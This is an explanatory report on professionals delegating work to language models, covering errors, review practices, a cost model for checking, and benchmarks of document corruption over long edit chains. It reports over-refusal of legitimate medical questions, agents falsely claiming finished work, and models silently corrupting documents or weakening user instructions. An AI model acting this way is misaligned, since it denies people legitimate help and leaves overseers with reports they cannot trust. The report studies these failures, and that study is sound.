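# Delegating professional work to language models: confident errors, refusals and expert supervision

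## What delegating professional work to a language model involves

When professionals delegate work to a large language model, they give it a task and review the result instead of doing each step themselves. For example, a lawyer asks for a complete brief, a doctor for a treatment plan, or an engineer for a load calculation or a code change. The professional corrects the result where necessary and remains responsible for it.

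A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run an enormous body of writing through it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure nudges the numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher one. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, turns this text-continuer into something that follows instructions. To write a reply, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with each token depending on everything before it:

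P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents whether a statement is true, so the model writes true and false statements by the same procedure. True statements are still often probable, because the training text contains many of them and later training rewards correct answers where somebody can check them.

An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as files, search and code. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a spreadsheet. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next step. This repeats until the model hands back a finished product. The person who set the task need not see any of these requests. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt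 Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a basic harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models they tested in it averaged eight to twelve tool calls per editing task.

### Asking and delegating

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguishes delegation from instruction by how much autonomy the person allows the system. In instruction, the person asks a question, compares the answer with their own judgement, and asks again, so every step stays under their direct control. In delegation, the person hands over a self-contained task and the system completes it on its own within set limits. Weiss gives the example of a researcher who sets up a chain of tools and agents to extract bibliographic details from a pile of papers and analyse the abstracts. The researcher specifies the work beforehand and may verify the results afterwards, but nobody takes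 part while the chain runs.

Doctors use language models both to ask questions and to delegate writing. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the monthly number of US clinicians using OpenEvidence, an AI-based clinical information platform, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions. This is mostly asking, since the doctor reads and weighs the answer before writing the order. But 30% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. In those cases, the model has already selected what to include and what to leave out when the doctor reads the text. Lawyers delegate similar work, including first drafts, file summaries and digests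 of long email chains, according to North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). In a more demanding example, Laban and colleagues tested models by having them split a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger into separate files by expense category.

People who do a task themselves check much of it as they work. A lawyer who reads a judgment in order to cite it confirms that it exists and roughly what it holds. When the work is delegated, checking becomes a separate task that somebody has to decide to do. Weiss describes disengagement from the output as the drawback of delegation, and he recommends verifying selectively and taking the task back when the output differs from what one expected. The danger he describes is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

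His remedy assumes that the user is an expert in the field and can judge the model's output. Laban and colleagues instead assume that people who delegate may lack the time or expertise to review the model's changes. The Harvard researchers' findings suggest that this concern applies even to highly trained people, since clinicians often used OpenEvidence to look for treatment options outside their own specialty. A cardiologist reviewing a model's plan for a skin disease, for example, is not an expert in that subject.

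### Errors, refusals and checks

A *confident error* is a false or harmful statement, or a wrong piece of work, that the model delivers with no sign of doubt. For example, a treatment plan might give ten times the right dose of a drug in the same tone as the correct lines around it. A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a confident error in which the model invents a source, quotation, fact or result. The standard example is a legal brief that cites a judgment no court ever gave. An *omission error* leaves out something the task required, such as a plan for a patient with chest pain that doesn't include troponin, the blood test for damage to the heart muscle. Omissions are hard to catch because every line on the page may be correct, so the reviewer has to know what should be there.

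Sometimes the model gives the professional less than they wanted and makes that clear. In *abstention*, the model replies that it does not know or cannot determine the answer. For example, when an engineer asks what load a beam can carry, the model might reply that it cannot work this out without the grade of the steel. That reply is useful, and often better than a number. How far a reader can rely on a model's expressions of doubt depends on its *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

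A *refusal* occurs when the model, or a filter around it, declines a request on safety or policy grounds rather than for lack of knowledge. It should refuse, for example, when a chemical engineer asks how to make a nerve agent. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one, as when an emergency doctor with an overdose patient asks how much paracetamol is lethal and is given a crisis line number instead of an answer. The filter is often a *safety classifier*, a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them. It can also trigger a *fallback*, in which a different, usually less capable, model answers the blocked request. A software engineer who asks a leading model to look for security holes in a client's login code may therefore get a weaker model's review. If she misses the notice of the switch, or there is none, she will trust the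 review more than she should.

Retrieval and verification are defences against a model's errors. In *retrieval*, a search supplies the model with documents to answer from and cite. A legal research tool, for example, looks up judgments on a point of law and passes them to the model, which writes a memorandum with links. In a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals for LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, 81% felt more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources, up from 70% a year before. However, LexisNexis sells legal sources, and comfort does not measure accuracy. A genuine judgment can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. In *verification*, a person or program checks for such errors before anybody uses the work. A lawyer opens each cited judgment and reads the passage. An engineer might repeat a calculation by a second method or run tests on changed code.

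### Why polish is no evidence, and why responsibility stays put

Professionals have long used the quality of writing as a rough guide to the quality of thought, and with human drafts the guide has some value. A junior lawyer who has not understood a statute tends to write vaguely about it, or to leave the page reference blank. The logic is that of Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief:

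odds that a passage is correct, given that it reads well = odds beforehand × P(reads well | correct) ÷ P(reads well | wrong)

Suppose that one citation in twenty in a model's draft is false, and that the false ones read as smoothly as the true ones. A reader who notices how well the draft reads should still put the chance that a given citation is false at one in twenty. Current models come very close to this case, because the same process generates the wording whether or not the content is right, and because training tends to reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Garbled text would still be a warning, but the models seldom produce it. In the LexisNexis report, Bhavisa Patel, who directs technology products at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, says that a polished look is no reason to rely on the work and that lawyers need to be able to test it against the underlying material.

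Professionals also hand work to one another, and sometimes pass on part of the responsibility. A cardiologist who takes a referral from a family doctor has passed examinations, carries insurance, owes the patient a duty of her own and can lose her licence. A language model has no licence and no patient of its own, and a court cannot discipline it. It is more like a trainee or a paralegal, whose drafts go out under a supervisor's name. Even a trainee is easier to supervise, because the supervisor learns the trainee's weak spots over months, while a software update can change a model overnight.

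Professional rules hold the person who signs the work responsible for it. Licensed engineers must have responsible charge of any work they seal, meaning direct control and personal supervision. Similarly, the American Medical Association's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. In a later framework, the association insisted that doctors remain central to patient care, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in that position. Many physicians also want clearer liability rules. When an American Medical Association survey asked them to rank seven regulatory steps that might increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability rules first, more than chose any other step.

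### How many professionals use these systems

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator found that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, according to Kemp's (2026) November report for Gallup, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Physicians and lawyers report much higher use. In the American Medical Association's survey from January and February, 72% of physicians used at least one AI application in their practice (the headline figure of 81% adds 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered). By November, more than half of the physicians surveyed by the medical network Doximity said they used AI daily, according to Vaidya's (2026) *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*.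 Among law-firm attorneys, Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) put weekly use at 70%, and use three or more times a week at 47%, up from 27% in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its 83% figure on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. The nearest figure for engineers is Gallup's 44% daily use in the technology sector, a rough proxy because it includes many people who are not engineers and leaves out the many engineers who work elsewhere. Gallup samples at random, while several of the other surveys come from companies that sell services to the professions they ask about. All of these figures count any use, even a single question, so they reveal little about how much work people delegate. A national tracker described in Nordqvist's (2026) *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* found that 45.2% of employed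 US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours.

### The order of the job

The professional first decides what to hand over and how much checking the result will need, then gives the model the task and its documents, which must stay intact through what may be a long series of edits. If the model refuses, or a weaker one answers in its place, the professional has to notice and find another way to get the work done. Before signing the work, the professional looks for errors, starting with any warning in the model's own answers and going on to the checks that suit a brief, a treatment plan or a piece of code. The whole search depends on a reviewer who may be tired, hurried or too trusting. In a firm, somebody must also supervise many such jobs at once, often after colleagues have already begun delegating. A survey by the software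 company 8am, reported by the ABA Journal in March 2026, found that nearly 70% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, while firm-wide adoption stood at 34%.

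## Choosing what to delegate and how much to check

The most detailed evidence on what experienced professionals delegate comes from software. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers working with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. Everyone had at least three years of professional experience, and the survey respondents averaged almost 13 years. The researchers counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent.

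| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting new code into old systems | 3 | 17 |
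| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Work that needs business or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

These developers trusted agents with jobs they could specify completely. All seven who mentioned vague or open-ended tasks called them unsuitable. The developers disagreed about using agents for planning, partly because many liked to discuss a design with an agent but would not let it decide on the design alone. They generally preferred to delegate small jobs, but one of the observed developers had used an agent to move a whole application to React, a common library for building web pages. It took three days instead of the two weeks he would have expected, and he knew of hardly any bugs since. The researchers suspect that this worked because React is so widely used and the old code gave the agent a pattern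 to follow.

The survey went to people active in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They probably think better of agents than most of their colleagues do, so their doubts carry more weight. But they were judging the agents of 2025, and a developer asked today would probably delegate larger and harder jobs.

A newer survey suggests that people still do some work without agents, for reasons that have little to do with what agents can do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 users of coding agents, with widely varying levels of experience, in August and September 2026. Asked when they work without an agent, 59% said when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 51% when they want to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

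When developers did delegate, 53% gave the agent high autonomy in testing and 51% in documentation, compared with 39% in security and compliance and 34% in planning. That ordering is sensible, but differences between activities accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6%. The remaining 70.3% includes variation in how each developer treats different activities, so developers may still be weighing the task in their own way, but they do not seem to share a standard for doing so.

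### Briefing the agent

Developers put much of their effort in before the agent starts. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own tasks, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. They identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating assets (saving recurring guidance for reuse). They then applied this scheme to developers' discussions on Reddit and found people managing the work of supervision by concentrating on the plan, having other agents do some of the supervising, and writing down instructions they would otherwise repeat.

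A good brief is specific and asks for a small part of the work at a time. In the sessions that Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed, developers named files, functions and libraries, described the new feature and often gave its purpose. One survey respondent described the agent as a smart kid who knows nothing about you or the outside world. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Another developer described three steps in detail but asked for only the first.

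The complaints in the survey by Wu and colleagues fit this habit. The most common reason for stepping in while an agent worked was that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). 51% had stepped in because it changed more than it was asked to, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Weiss advises professionals to learn a job in conversation with the model first, and to delegate the whole job only once they know how to structure it.

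### How much they review

Nine of the 13 developers observed were working in their own field, and all nine reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, who were doing unfamiliar work, let the agent take the lead and did not necessarily read the code. They watched what the program did and rejected some of the agent's choices, such as installing extra software. The last developer used the agent only to explain the code and did the editing himself. The developers therefore checked the agent's work less closely when they knew less about the subject, though 13 people observed by a researcher are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

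Developers report less thorough habits when they are not being observed. In the 2026 survey, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. But 69% agreed that reading line by line cannot keep up with the output, and half said they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Some of an agent's actions, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, leave no trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other respondents who did. The 65 respondents who work on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. A quick approval can be reasonable when the action is routine, and the survey could not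 separate out those cases. Still, the result suggests that higher stakes do not reliably lead to closer checking.

People who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and treats this as a sign that approval becomes a habit. But Anthropic was arguing for a mode that asks less often, and most of the requests were probably harmless. The Decoder reported that new users approve every action in advance in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

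### Lawyers and doctors

For lawyers and doctors, the evidence comes mostly from surveys, interviews and logs, and it covers what they delegate more than how they check it. In a January 2026 survey of 848 UK legal professionals, reported in LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work*, 66% used AI for legal research. Respondents preferred specialist legal platforms for client-facing work with high liability and used general tools more for internal drafting. LexisNexis sells such platforms, so this result suits it, but the distinction is sound because losing a case over a bad filing is much worse than being embarrassed by a clumsy internal memo. Law360 found that AI use was growing quickly in contract review, court filings and trial preparation, although most use was still for what it calls "surface level" tasks such as summaries.

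Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, describe a more cautious arrangement. Every participant interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) insisted on human verification. Several would let an AI tool make a first pass through recorded evidence, then watch the recordings themselves to confirm what it found and catch what it missed. They would use it to start their legal research but still do their own, since they have to argue in court without it. One doubted that a tool could find the best approach to a case, because "everything is also so personality specific". Delegating with complete checking may improve the result, but it saves little time on the recordings.

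The largest record of tasks delegated in medicine comes from Duke University's hospitals. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of Scout, a tool that answers questions about a single patient's record. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 doctors, nurses and other staff gave it 80,465 tasks, which included finding facts, summarising a hospital stay, extracting data and drafting notes. The heaviest fifth of users accounted for 59% of the tasks. Of the 342 people whose sixth month the logs covered, only 157 used Scout in that month.

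The Scout logs show that doctors will delegate reading when the result is easy to check. Every claim in an answer has a citation, and clicking it opens the note or laboratory result behind the claim. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so the logs don't show whether doctors would delegate those decisions. In an earlier randomised trial across seven specialties, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6% with no unacceptable loss of accuracy or completeness. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims by hand and found no fabrications, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

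Doctors also delegate work to AI tools that their institutions have not supplied. *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (2026) gathered 44 completed responses from clinicians, who used these tools for administration, clinical work, research, study and teaching. The sample is too small to show how common each use is.

### How often an agent can do the whole job

Professionals know from experience which tasks an agent has handled for them before. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives a wider estimate of what agents can handle. It tests them on real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

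By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The choice of model can therefore double the chance of getting acceptable work, and an opinion formed on last year's agents is a poor guide to current ones.

Even the best agent still fails to match the professional on nearly six projects in ten. A failed project may contain a good draft that an expert could finish in an hour, and the score gives no credit for that. It also leaves out the time a client would need to tell a pass from a failure, which matters because agents don't reliably report their own failures: 41% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often saw one claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Freelance projects also differ from legal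 briefs and treatment plans, so the score does not carry over directly to those fields. (FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, sets a comparable standard for software by asking whether a project's maintainer would accept the change.)

### When checking pays, and for whom

A success rate alone cannot settle how much to check. That also depends on what checking costs, how many errors it finds and who suffers from the ones that remain. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put these quantities into one set of equations. The chance that a task ends in success is

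p = (1 − d)·pw + d·pa + d·(1 − pa)·f(s)·pw

Here pw is the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand, and pa is the AI's chance. The worker delegates with probability d and then puts effort s, between 0 and 1, into checking. The function f(s) is the chance that this effort exposes an error if there is one. The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand, and the middle term covers delegated tasks that the AI gets right. The last term covers delegated tasks where the AI errs but the worker notices, discards the output and redoes the task correctly.

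Effort has diminishing returns. In the worked version f(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking ability. With an ability of 1, an effort of 0.5 finds half the errors, and doubling the effort finds only two thirds. The cost is

cost = (1 − d)·Cw + d·[Ca + Cv(s) + (1 − pa)·f(s)·Cw]

with Cw for doing the task by hand, Ca for running the AI and Cv(s) for checking. The last part is the price of redoing the work after finding an error.

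The worker and the institution, such as a hospital or law firm, then value the same outcome differently:

payoff = benefit × p − loss × (1 − p) − weight × cost

By default, the worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears all of the effort, which gives it a weight of 1. The institution gains 14, loses 12 and bears only 0.3 of the effort. These values were chosen to make the effects easy to see, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. The defaults also include pw = 0.75, pa = 0.65, Ca = 0 and Cv(s) = s.

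If doing a task by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 3, the total payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 3 = 1.5. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Way of working | Chance of success | Cost | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 0.65 | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, checked (ability 1, effort 0.65) | 0.80 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 8.4 |

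Delegating without checking doubles the worker's payoff but lowers the institution's. It reduces the probability of success by 0.10. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 1.4 on average but saves 3 in effort. For the institution the difference is 26, so it loses 2.6 on average and saves only 0.9.

Good checking makes both the worker and the institution better off. Finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 3 = 7.5 to the worker, because redoing the task succeeds 75% of the time and subtracts 3 from the worker's payoff. Since the AI errs 35% of the time, a check that caught every error would be worth 0.35 × 7.5 = 2.625. A worker with an ability of 1 increases effort to about 0.65, beyond which more checking would lower their payoff, and finds 56% of the errors. The institution would get a higher payoff, about 8.9, if the worker checked at full effort, but the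 worker has no incentive to do so.

A worker with little checking ability has no reason to start checking. The first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α, where α is the worker's checking ability, so checking is worthwhile only if 2.625 × 2α is greater than 1, or α is above about 0.19. Below that, a rational worker delegates, checks nothing and gets 3.1, while the institution gets 4.9 instead of 6.6. Between about 0.19 and 0.37, the worker does check, but finds too few errors to bring the institution back to what it had before the AI arrived. The institution loses out even though the worker is neither lazy nor overtrusting. It could train the worker and still see no benefit until their ability passed 0.37.

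Improving the AI can make the institution worse off. Consider a fast worker who cannot check the AI's output and can do the task by hand at a cost of 1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker's payoff is 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating, so the worker keeps the task and the institution's payoff is 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker's payoff from delegating rises to 3.8, so the worker delegates and the institution's payoff drops to 6.2. The switch is abrupt because each payoff is linear in the level of delegation, d, so the best choice is to delegate either fully or not at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also tried a version in which heavier delegation carries an extra cost. Some workers then delegate part of the time, but the conflict of interest remains. A shortage of time makes the conflict worse by ruling out manual work or careful checking.

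### Do the assumptions hold?

The equations assume that the worker knows how often the AI errs. Few professionals do, and the error rate changes with every task and every new model. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi tested a case in which workers believe the AI is right 70% of the time but it is actually right 65% of the time, and the region in which the institution loses grew. A larger overestimate does more damage. If the excellent checker in the table believes the AI is right 90% of the time, the best effort appears to be 0.11. That effort finds 18% of the errors and leaves the institution with about 6.1, less than if the worker had never delegated. Reviewers also have little chance to learn their own f(s), because nobody records the errors they miss.

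The paper assumes that a worker who finds an error redoes the task as well as if the AI had never touched it. This is doubtful because tasks the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, and someone who has just read a wrong answer may find it difficult to think past it. If the chance of success on redoing falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the worker checks as before, the overall chance drops from 0.80 to 0.75, no better than working by hand. The paper does examine tasks of varying difficulty, and finds that some workers still gain and others still lose. It also tests corrections that take less work because they reuse part of the AI's output, and these change the results little. But it still assumes that seeing the AI's answer doesn't affect the worker's chance of success at redoing the task.

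The model covers one worker and one task, but real work repeats. Over time, a reviewer may learn where a system tends to fail, or may lose the skill of doing the task, which is presumably why half of the developers keep some work for practice. Two independent checks that each find half the errors will together find three quarters, but a person who reads the same page twice may miss the same errors both times. Earlier mistakes can also feed into later steps. Laban and colleagues built the benchmark DELEGATE-52 to measure this problem in long chains of edits.

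Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi fit their equations to data from only one clinician, who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. A case counted as right only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician alone got 17 cases right, the AI alone 14, and the clinician with the AI 15. The estimate that this clinician detects about 9% of the AI's errors therefore rests on a single case. Huang and colleagues also excluded cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI answer, because their equations don't allow for false alarms. They present the fit as an illustration, which is appropriate given so little data. The conflict of interest doesn't depend on this fit, because it requires only that checking takes the reviewer effort and that someone else bears most of the harm from an error.

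### Deciding in practice

A professional will rarely be able to fill in these equations, but can use the comparison at their centre. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance the check finds it × value of fixing it > cost of the check

The value of fixing an error should reflect the harm it could do to the client, patient or user, not just the reviewer's embarrassment. A wrong date in a limitation defence can end a client's claim, while the same mistake in a note to a colleague only requires a second email. It helps to set the level of checking before the output arrives, since the safety-critical developers show how easily people approve output quickly even when the stakes are high.

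Tasks that look alike can take very different amounts of time to check. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each with a 5% chance of being false, and opening each one takes two minutes. Checking them all takes an hour and, if the errors are independent, has a 79% chance of exposing at least one, so the check is easily worth doing. A summary of a 2,000-page file is much harder to check, because the only sure way to find omissions is to read the file. Links such as Scout's make it quick to confirm the claims in the summary, but they don't help the reader find facts it left out.

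When full checking would take too much work, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives a lawyer five options: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts that can be checked and where its reliability is known, check everything anyway, or check what one can and accept the remaining risk. The duties it describes rule out relying on output with no review. The lawyer also needs evidence of how well the tool performs on the specific task, not just in general. The third option, splitting the task, will often be best. The lawyer with the 2,000-page file might have the model build a chronology with page references, then personally check those references and read the key witness statements in full.

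Being able to undo an error limits the harm only if somebody notices it in time. Developers can restore an earlier version of their code, so they can let an agent experiment on a copy. But nobody can take back an email to a client, a password sent to an outside service, a filed brief or a drug the patient has already taken. The check therefore belongs just before the irreversible step, even if the reviewer checked the drafts lightly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of the developers wanted their agents to stop and ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

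Finally, the reviewer should ask whether they could have done the task themselves. If not, they will probably find fewer errors and may be unable to fix those they find, so both f(s) and pw fall. The developers doing unfamiliar work managed because they could see whether the program ran, and so could judge it without reading the code. The cardiologist reviewing a model's plan for a skin disease has no such signal and should send the plan to a dermatologist.

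## Keeping documents intact over long tasks

A single delegated edit is fairly easy to check against the original file. After twenty edits, the file may have a new structure, and a figure that went wrong in the fourth edit looks like any other figure. In this kind of silent corruption, the model damages content it should have preserved and doesn't mention it in its reply. DELEGATE-52, which Laban and colleagues released in April 2026, measures this damage by comparing the edited document with the original.

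### How the experiment works

DELEGATE-52 contains 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, Python code, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten editing tasks. It also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which cover a related topic but are irrelevant to the tasks.

Grading thousands of edits by hand would be expensive, so the researchers gave every task an inverse. For the task of splitting a ledger by expense category, the inverse is to merge the files again:

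category files = model(original ledger, "split by category")

restored ledger = model(category files, "merge into one ledger")

score = similarity(original ledger, restored ledger)

A model that makes no mistakes returns the ledger it started with and scores 100. Splitting would normally destroy the order of the entries, so tasks like this one also require a record of it. The restored ledger then goes through another round trip, usually with a different task. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the researchers compare the result with the original ledger. Each edit runs in a new session, and Laban told VentureBeat that the models have no information about whether a step is forward or backward. They therefore cannot simply reverse the previous edit.

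For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that reads the document as a set of parts, such as the entries in a ledger or the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares those parts. Harmless changes to spacing or quotation marks lower the score little or not at all. The researchers also tested each program by deleting parts of a document. With a quarter of the parts gone, the score had to be 75 or lower.

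### How much the models damaged

After 20 edits, the 19 models had degraded an average of 50% of the content. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had degraded about 25% on average. Python was the only domain in which most models scored at least 98, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that threshold in 11 of the 52 domains. Models did better on repetitive, structured documents than on ordinary prose, so success with code is weak evidence of how well a model will edit a witness statement.

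Most of the damage came in sudden drops, even though the averages make the decline look gradual. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had had at least one such drop, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Many documents therefore stayed fairly intact while others lost a great deal.

The timing of the drops suggests that some documents and tasks are much riskier than others. In GPT 5.4's first round trip, 13.9% of runs had a drop of this size. If each of the ten round trips had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs (1 − 0.861¹⁰) would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. The relay also repeats its tasks, which probably explains part of the gap because repetition does less harm. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated one task throughout, but only 67% when the tasks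 varied. Either way, a trial on a copy of one's own document is more informative than the average score.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. Missing parts accounted for 70–73% of the damage done by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest of the damage was content that was present but wrong. Altered content is harder to notice than missing content because the document doesn't get shorter. Counting the entries in a ledger, for example, won't reveal a wrong amount.

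### What makes the damage worse

The researchers varied the conditions for several models. GPT 5.4's scores were:

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| No distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Basic tools added | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The last two rows come from a separate test on five kinds of document with no distractors, so they are comparable only with each other. Document length and irrelevant files both did far more harm after 20 edits than after two. A short trial can therefore understate the risk of working with a long document or a cluttered folder. In a relay of 100 edits, GPT 5.4's losses slowed but did not stop, and its score fell below 60.

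Across the four models tested, using tools through the basic harness lowered the final score by about 6 points on average. This is surprising, since a program can move a thousand ledger entries without changing a digit. According to Laban, the score fell because the models could not reliably write correct programs for so many file formats and often fell back on reading and rewriting whole files. He recommends narrow tools made for the format, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

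### Do the results still apply?

In May 2026, the researchers clarified their claims in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, and reports that strong models lost roughly 19–34%, but less than 1% for Python. It also notes that the harness was simple, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. Such a reduction is plausible, but Microsoft sells these systems and gives no figures for how much they help.

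The round trips are also somewhat artificial, since few accountants split a ledger and merge it again ten times. A low score does not identify which of the two edits failed. The models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. The design also has no human comparison, because a person who had just split a ledger would remember doing so when asked to merge it.

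The biggest limitation now is age. The paper's newest model is GPT 5.4, from March 2026, and it reports that scores rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 in 16 months. Laban expects models to reach near-perfect scores soon. The 25% figure therefore describes early-2026 models in a basic setup and is not a reliable error rate for the agents people use today.

Newer agents have been tested on shorter jobs, and the best do well on simple edits. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 642 cases of editing in Microsoft Word, checking both the requested change and selected content that should have stayed the same. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1%, while three human participants averaged 82.8%. When a case combined several edits, the agent's pass rate fell from 87.5% to 84.4%, and the human average fell from 85.2% to 69.4%. The choice of agent matters a lot, since the weakest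 of the eight passed only 29.2% of the combined cases. Some errors don't show on the page. For example, an agent may type bullet characters instead of creating a real list, and the formatting then breaks when somebody adds an item.

Changes that must stay consistent across several files are much harder. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three agents on 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On the 50 easy tasks, OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made every requested change but passed only 42 tasks. In the other eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. No agent passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which each involved a workbook, a presentation and a document. A pass required every check to succeed, and exact-text checks can reject acceptable wording, so some failed files may still have been useful. But Codex scored only 44 out of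 100 on the required updates alone, a score that doesn't depend on whether it left other content untouched.

Two failures by another agent, WorkBuddy, show what a reviewer might miss. In one, according to the person running the agent, it replaced a formula for an average with the formula's current result. The cell was correct that day but would not have updated when the data changed. In the other, the agent correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice be compliant.

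Newer models also sometimes change the request itself. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 silently altered or weakened the instructions in 42.8% of 145 business prompts, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The average for 13 other models was 5.8%.

A good current agent can therefore make a single edit about as reliably as a person, at least in Word. None of these newer tests includes 20 varied edits in a row, so they do not show how quickly damage builds up with current agents. Until somebody measures that, long unchecked runs on important documents are hard to justify.

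### A working procedure

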